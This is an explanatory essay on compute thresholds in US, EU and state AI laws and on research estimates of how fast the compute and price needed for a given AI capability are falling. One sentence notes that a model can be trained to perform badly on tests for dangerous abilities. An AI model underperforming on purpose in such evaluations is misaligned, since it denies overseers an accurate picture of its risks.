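# Falling AI costs and the case against compute thresholds in regulation

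## What is a compute threshold, and which laws have used one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to whoever trains an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023 the United States government, the European Union and several American states have included compute thresholds in orders, statutes and bills, most often at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A developer whose model takes more than that to train may have to publish a safety plan, for example, or report accidents to a public authority. Developers below the threshold usually have no duties under that law.

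Scholars and some AI companies have supported the device. Its critics object that better algorithms and falling prices will make any fixed number obsolete.

### What the number counts

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as a multiplication or an addition. American laws usually use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", so that steps on whole numbers count too. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), a law-journal article that sets out the case for these thresholds, compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

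These models consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making the model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. One answer takes far less computation than training, but a popular model gives so many answers that its lifetime inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds discussed here do not count computation from the public's use of a model.

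There are two common ways to work out training compute. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then only the active ones go into the formula.)

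The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips really achieve. They lose the rest waiting for data and for one another.

A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations under the first formula. If the developer has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. The run then lasts about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates could work backwards to the same total. This model would be over the European threshold of 10²⁵ and well under the American one of 10²⁶. The same chips would have to run for about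 181 days to reach 10²⁶. At an assumed round figure of $2 per chip per hour, renting them for that long would cost about $139 million.

The formulas don't specify which computation to count. Most of the computation in developing a model happens in pre-training, a long first stage on broad data. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard, and that published estimates normally cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act counts all computation used to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's current law also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

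Which stages of training a law counts can decide whether it applies to a model. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is under a 10²⁶ threshold if only pre-training counts, but over it under California's rule, which counts both. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would, while using a small fraction of the compute.

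### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers chose compute because it goes together with capability, meaning what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve as its compute, data and parameters all increase. These relationships are known as scaling laws.

Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scoring is often the measure that matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. If they are correct, a regulator cannot easily foresee which abilities the next large model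 will have, which is a reason to look closely at the largest training runs before anyone has found anything alarming in them.

The rest of the case for compute thresholds is administrative. Pistillo and colleagues list six properties that make compute attractive to a regulator. One is its link with capability. Another is that developers cannot do without it, so using less compute to avoid the threshold tends to produce a weaker model, though the critics dispute this. Compute can also be measured and compared across different machines. Developers must plan a large run anyway, so they can estimate its compute in advance and know before they start whether the law will apply to them. Outsiders can check the amount afterwards, at least in principle, because companies that rent out computing time already bill by the chip-hour.

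The last of the six properties is cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, and researchers have estimated $70 million to $290 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A threshold set at that level spares universities, small companies and individual programmers without the statute having to exempt them by name. This works only while computing stays expensive, and cost is the property most vulnerable to falling prices.

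Regulators could instead test each model for dangerous abilities and regulate those that have them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that tested capabilities correspond more closely to risk than compute does, but they object on practical grounds. Tests give reliable results only after the developer has paid to train the model. There is no standard set of tests, and two competent evaluators can disagree. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test, or to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. And failing to find a dangerous ability hardly proves that the model lacks it.

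So they use compute only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The threshold selects a small group of models for closer examination, early and with little effort. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, its developer has borne some unnecessary burden. Missing a harmful model is harder to correct, because a model below the threshold gets no closer examination unless the law provides another way to select it.

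Under the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply the rules for models above the compute threshold to a model below it if that model's capabilities or impact match theirs. The 2023 US executive order also covered some models below its main threshold by setting a second, much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These models need far less compute than general language models but could still help someone make a weapon.

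### The laws and their triggers

The table is current as of early December 2026. The triggers listed for the first three measures come from Pistillo and colleagues. The wording for California's SB 53 is from the version published by the California Department of Technology, and the last row is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Status |
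|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models using mainly biological sequence data | Report training plans, safety measures and the results of adversarial testing to the federal government | Revoked by President Trump, January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million; separate rule for fine-tuned models | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, outside audits | Vetoed, September 2024 |
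| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations, counted cumulatively | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, later modifications included | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
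| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Applies to "frontier developers", as in California and New York | Frontier-safety duties closely related to those two states' | Passed; awaiting signature in mid-2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations, later modifications included | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside verification for the biggest developers | In House committee; under revision |

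The date for New York comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, listed the Illinois measure as pending signature. By July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan listed the Illinois measure with the California and New York laws as a closely related state statute.

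SB 1047 had the most complicated trigger. A model had to meet both the compute test and the cost test, so a cheap training run over 10²⁶ operations would not have qualified. With the hypothetical chips from the earlier example, a run of just over 10²⁶ operations would fail the cost test once the rental price dropped below about $1.44 an hour. If developers fine-tuned someone else's covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the result counted as a new covered model; otherwise, it remained a derivative of the old one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things to its focus on the largest and most expensive models.

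The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers that the most capable models pose on a large scale. The EU threshold covered existing models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, while the American one was meant for the next generation. The American threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and Pistillo and colleagues knew of no model above it when they wrote.

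Yet legislators kept using 10²⁶ after both of the US measures that introduced it were gone. It appears in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. It was also in Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate this year after the White House declared its opposition (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Copying seems to explain much of this. The federal bill's sentence on what to include in the count matches California's almost word for word, with "substantial modification" where California has "material modifications". Nothing in either definition suggests that anyone worked out the figure again.

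Both texts also legally define a "frontier model" as any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. The two meanings coincided when no known model had exceeded the threshold, but the legal definition stays fixed as capabilities advance.

### The FRONTIER Act up to December 2026

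Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Its lowest tier depends on compute alone. Any developer that exceeds the compute threshold must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or at release, and must report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of the model's parameters or a loss of control over it. The two higher tiers also depend on revenue and spending. The second adds a published safety framework with yearly audits, and the third adds continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day.

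This bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Because the bill defines a frontier model by its training compute, the Secretary could not use this power on a dangerous model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that it was referred to House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action as of September. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The text had still not been released ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues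 (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Those changes would let stricter state laws stand, widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would alter the compute figure.

On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Unless the House and Senate pass Trahan's bill within weeks, she will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where the Democrats will hold both chambers.

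### Two ways for a fixed number to fail

Critics argue that lawmakers care about what a model can do, but the statute sets a threshold for how much computing went into it, and the relation between the two keeps changing. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, also rises. A threshold that was suitable when the legislature voted therefore becomes less suitable each year and eventually covers the wrong models.

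A compute threshold can be under-inclusive, meaning that it misses models that pose the risk the law is meant to catch. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the year the law passes. If the compute needed halves every year (an invented rate), it falls to exactly 10²⁶ after one year, which already escapes the law. After two years it is 5 × 10²⁵, so a developer can build the dangerous model with half the threshold amount.

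A compute threshold can also cover models that do not pose the risk, a problem called over-inclusion. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example cost about $139 million. If renting chips became five times cheaper, the same run would cost about $28 million, and many companies that the threshold was not meant to cover could afford it. By then their models might be well behind the best available, but the duties would still apply.

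A law's compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones in the same year, and moving the threshold can't fix both problems. Lowering it to cover small dangerous models also brings in more harmless ones, and raising it exempts more of both.

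## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The yearly halving in the last example was an invented rate. Researchers' central estimates of the real rate range from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall each year, partly because of uncertainty and partly because they measured different things.

### Operations and dollars

Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency multiplies by g every year, then after t years the capability takes

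C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

With g = 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations now will take 3 × 10²⁶ in a year and 10²⁶ in two. The compute needed halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, which is about 7.6 months at g = 3, 4.6 months at g = 6 and 2 months at g = 60. If a capability starts at ten times a legal threshold, the compute it needs falls to the threshold after 2.1 years at g = 3 and in under seven months at g = 60.

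Chips improve as well, which is a separate trend. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes up both trends. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites data from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that price-performance grows about 1.3 times a year. Call that factor h. The dollar cost of a capability then falls by g × h each year:

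cost(t) = cost₀ / (g × h)ᵗ

The run of 10²⁶ operations from the previous section cost about $139 million. With g = 3 and h = 1.3, the operations needed for the same capability fall 27-fold in three years, to 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the price of each operation falls 2.2-fold, so the cost falls to about $2.3 million. If algorithms had not improved, the cost would still have fallen to $63 million, but the run would need the same 10²⁶ operations and its legal position would not change. Only g changes the number of operations, which is what a compute threshold is based on. The formula does not include the price users pay for a finished model's answers.

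### How researchers have estimated the rate

The figure of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, mostly Wikipedia articles. The measure was loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting the next token. They began with a known scaling law:

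loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. To account for better methods, Ho and his colleagues treated a later model as though it had more parameters and more data than it really had, by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. They then looked for the growth rates that best fitted the results. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the rates for parameters and data combine into one rate for compute.

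They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to 3. The ten best-fitting versions of their equation gave a similar median but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

These numbers have several limitations. Developers adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The equation also treats every developer in a given year as equally skilled, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result badly in either direction. Anson Ho, the lead author, grants the point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, saying the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The estimate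 also leaves out everything after pre-training, where much recent progress has happened.

Ho led a second attempt, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used benchmarks, meaning standard tests of ability, instead of loss. New models soon outgrow any single benchmark. So the team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. They then related capability to training compute:

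capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data. It averaged 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly efficiency factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

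The least reliable input is k, because only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The k from Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20. A lower k means that compute explains less of the improvement and methods explain more. With the confidence intervals included, the factor ranges from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate, which also uses the simplest method, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which MIRI's technical governance team released on 24 December 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The slope of each line gives the factor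 by which the compute needed falls each year. The median across levels is 16×. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose himself, is 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

Without the 45-point level, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, that average drops from 57 to about 25. The line at 45 points falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, based on only seven months of data from 2025. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Scher points out that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic discovery during that week. He also shows that the line stays steep without Grok 3, so that model doesn't fully explain the steepness. Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimates the factor at 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

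Ho and his co-authors had tried nearly the same method in an appendix to the 2025 paper. They got a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400, and called the estimate unreliable because they had so little data. Scher replied that the method Ho and his co-authors preferred got k from just 12 models. Both complaints about thin data seem fair to me.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper, criticised Scher's analysis in the comments below it. He wrote that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, so later models look better than they are. But he agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for what Scher was measuring. Both then made forecasts about a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in September 2025. Scher expected that a year later someone could match its score with 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentyfold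 fall. Shah forecast 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenfold fall, though he relied on Scher's data. Ho has also raised his estimate. His best guess in 2026, including all stages of training, is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

### First arrival and imitation

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls for other developers after the first has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved. Measuring that properly would require knowing, for example, what the methods of 2020 would have achieved with the compute of 2025, and nobody ran that experiment.

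Imitation can easily be faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and often know roughly how to reach it. The leader may also have used much more compute than the methods of the day required, in which case the first follower seems to make a large advance just by wasting less.

Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for under-inclusion. The first model with a given dangerous ability may well come from a very large training run, which a threshold near the frontier would cover. In the formula, C₀ is the compute used in that first run, and the catch-up rate determines how soon others can reach the same ability with less compute than the threshold.

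Part of the gap between the estimates comes from distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3 per cent of the training compute. That saving was possible only because someone had already trained BERT, and the usual figures for DistilBERT leave out the compute this took. Developers also can't use distillation to go beyond what the stronger model can do.

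In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis, although developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Scher kept them in, because anyone who wants to catch up will use whatever models already exist. His choice is better for a compute threshold, because the legal test is how much compute went into the new model. The EU's count for a distilled model would be somewhat higher than Scher's, because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

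The estimates also leave out inference, the compute used to run a model, which a regulator might want to count. Scher compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed fell about 40-fold a year. But the newer one is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering, so it costs more to run. Some of the compute saved in training has moved to inference, which training thresholds don't count. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because running a model for a single dangerous task would still be cheap. Shah disagrees, at least for harder tasks that models can only just do.

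### Better data or better algorithms

"Algorithmic" may be the wrong word for much of this progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of it comes from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter those pages heavily, add artificial text, and choose the mixture to suit the tasks they care about. None of the three main estimates can separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

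Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much better data and better model recipes each reduced the compute needed for training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. They trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Switching both together from the 2019 versions to the 2025 versions made training only about 15 times as efficient, equivalent to 1.57 times a year.

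That is well below 3 a year. Patel and Han offer several reasons, among them that many improvements to model design only help in much larger runs. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have room to absorb mediocre text. Whether the saving came from data or algorithms makes no difference to a compute threshold, but it does affect how long the trend can last. Most of their collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, and a selection can only be improved so many times.

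### Smaller runs gain less

The formula assumes that g is the same for a small training run as for a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training less than ten times as efficient, and this combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains.

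The big exception was the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. For a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and for a harder target 29 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² operations. They estimate a total gain at that size of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, and the benefits of both depend on the size of the run. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the same period may be only about 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year, which is no faster than chips get cheaper.

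The study's largest experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs it draws conclusions about, which Epoch AI calls a heroic extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a good deal over the year before its article, although training compute had not grown much. Gains from scale can't easily explain that improvement. Scale and better data probably each account for part of the measured progress, but nobody knows how much.

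If gains do depend on scale, a hobbyist with a few chips benefits much less than the headline rates imply. I don't think this reassures a regulator very much, because a developer can stay just under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still train a large model. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations is thousands of times larger than the 2023 run in Gundlach's extrapolation, and gets nearly all the benefit. Scale dependence matters more for long forecasts, because as C(t) shrinks, training runs reach scales where the innovations help less, and the formula with a constant g overestimates how fast C(t) falls.

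It also makes past rates a poor guide to future ones. A series of ever larger modern models seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with the LSTM, even if nobody invents anything new. When compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage.

### Would limits on compute slow the trend?

Researchers need compute to invent better algorithms, so restricting compute might also slow the decline in C(t). Barnett tested this in the 2025 paper. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments in each innovation's original publication.

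The amounts of compute were often small. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and about half under a cap of eight modern chips per research group.

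He counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in a large model. That later work may be the expensive part. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in a small test, so researchers without much compute could overlook it. On their account, shortages of energy or chips might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

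The compute needed to develop a typical innovation is also rising, by about 2.5 times a year among innovations that need more than a negligible amount. Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ operations by 2028 and thinks caps near that level might then have some effect.

None of this helps the existing laws much, because they place duties on the developers of very large models and do not ration compute. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a hundred times Barnett's projected median for 2028, so researchers can keep making the discoveries that erode the threshold without coming near it.

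### Three years on from 10²⁶

Suppose a capability took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, the month of the American executive order. The table applies each yearly rate for three years. The last column uses the rental price from the earlier example, $2 per chip per hour, and doesn't account for hardware improvements.

| Yearly factor | Source of the rate | Total fall | Operations needed in October 2026 | Rental cost |
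|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $15 million |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.1 million |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | $640,000 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1,000-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | $139,000 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 4,100-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | $34,000 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | $640 |

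The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that one rented chip could do in two weeks what took 16,000 chips half a year in 2023. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in more than a decade of data, and they warned against assuming that modern methods let a tiny model match a very large one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the range of estimates at 3- to 60-fold a year. That is a fair summary of the literature, but the high end has less support than the low end over three years.

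Scher's steepest trend lines cover only months, but his data include a longer record for the level that GPT-4 reached in March 2023. By July 2025, the compute needed for that level had been falling by a factor of about 8.6 a year, a rate that includes distillation, reasoning models and any gains from training for the tests. I would therefore use a factor of 3 to 10 a year as the working range over three years, which puts the requirement in October 2026 between 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A factor of 16 or more a year may be right for the first months after a capability appears, when other developers have the most inefficiency to remove.

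Even this range is based on text prediction and general benchmarks. Nobody has measured how fast the compute falls for a specifically dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, and it could fall faster or slower than the average. But critics can make their case about under-inclusion with the lowest rate in the table, a factor of 2.1 a year. At that rate, a developer could reach the 2023 capability after three years with about a ninth of the compute that triggers the American laws.

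## How fast are AI prices falling, and do prices bear on training thresholds?

Critics of compute thresholds often say that AI gets about ten times cheaper every year, a simpler figure than any in that table. It comes from the prices customers pay to run finished models. Companies charge by the token, usually quoting a price per million, and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends in.

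### Where "tenfold a year" comes from

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the claim in *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, November 2024). Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021, for OpenAI's GPT-3, to $0.06 three years later, for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. That is a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4 in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or 12-fold a year. Appenzeller looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warns that developers can train a model on the test itself.

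Three months later, Sam Altman gave the same rate in *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls "about 10x every 12 months". His evidence was that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but Epoch AI's price records show only a fivefold fall, from $37.50 to $7.50 per million tokens. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that came out two months after GPT-4o at $0.26, which is 144 times cheaper than GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data, human judges prefer GPT-4o mini to GPT-4 in head-to-head comparisons, but it scores lower on MMLU, so it is debatable whether the two are at the same level. Neither fall matches Altman's tenfold a year. Fivefold over 14 months is about fourfold a year, and 150-fold over 16 months is about 43-fold a year.

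The same records allow a cleaner calculation. On 30 November 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens and scored 64.8 on MMLU. On 3 October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B beat that score for $0.07. The price had fallen by a factor of 20 / 0.07 = 286 in 1.84 years, so

yearly factor = 286^(1/1.84) ≈ 21.5

OpenAI itself made a large part of the price cut in just over three months, when it released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023. The price then fell 29-fold in the 19 months to October 2024. Starting from that model instead of the previous one reduces the estimated annual decline from 21-fold (or 19-fold if the longer period is counted as 23 months) to about 8-fold.

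### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell, for many score levels on six benchmarks, by fitting a trend line through the cheapest models at each level. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. The fastest trends all begin after January 2024, and the median rises to 200-fold a year with only the data from after that date.

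The trend lines showing the fastest price falls are short. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond fell from $6 to $0.18 in under eight months, but that trend line includes only four models, the minimum Epoch AI accepted. Scher's steepest estimates of training efficiency had the same weakness. Epoch AI also suspects that training models to do well on benchmarks, which was Shah's objection to Scher's figures, has become more common since 2024.

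A price per token can also mislead because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job:

price of a task = tokens used × price per token

Suppose an older model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs one cent. A newer reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens but generates 20,000 tokens before it answers, which costs two cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of solving the problem has doubled. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its token-price trends for this reason.

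In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of running a benchmark fell at a fixed score between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used by the prices charged at the time, and based their estimates on the models that were the best value when they appeared. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, it fell 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points that result is compatible with no fall at all. Their overall estimate is a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

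Over the same period, running the best available model through these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even while prices fall. For example, if prices fall tenfold but a small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the newest level of performance costs ten times as much as the previous one did. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

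The price of a task can also fall while the price of a token rises. Epoch AI found that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, so the price per token had nearly tripled. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year for a given capability.

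The slowest estimates of the fall in prices are for the market as a whole. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and a common capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. A tenfold annual fall would be 90 per cent. Individual models hardly changed in price after release. Capability became cheaper because developers kept releasing better models at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. On the central estimate, the whole decline took place in 2025, with no fall from January to July 2026.

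Zhu's rate depends on which models it includes. Among models above the 75th percentile of capability at the start of 2025, the lowest price fell about 2.3-fold a year, still far from tenfold. But for 56 models with usage records from 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year, and about 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models customers used most. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into price tiers and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

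| Source | What the price is for | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed MMLU score, 2021–2024 | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score, six benchmarks | 50-fold (range 9 to 900) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, all models on sale, 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold (interval 1.1 to 2.4) |
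| Du | Tokens within a price tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

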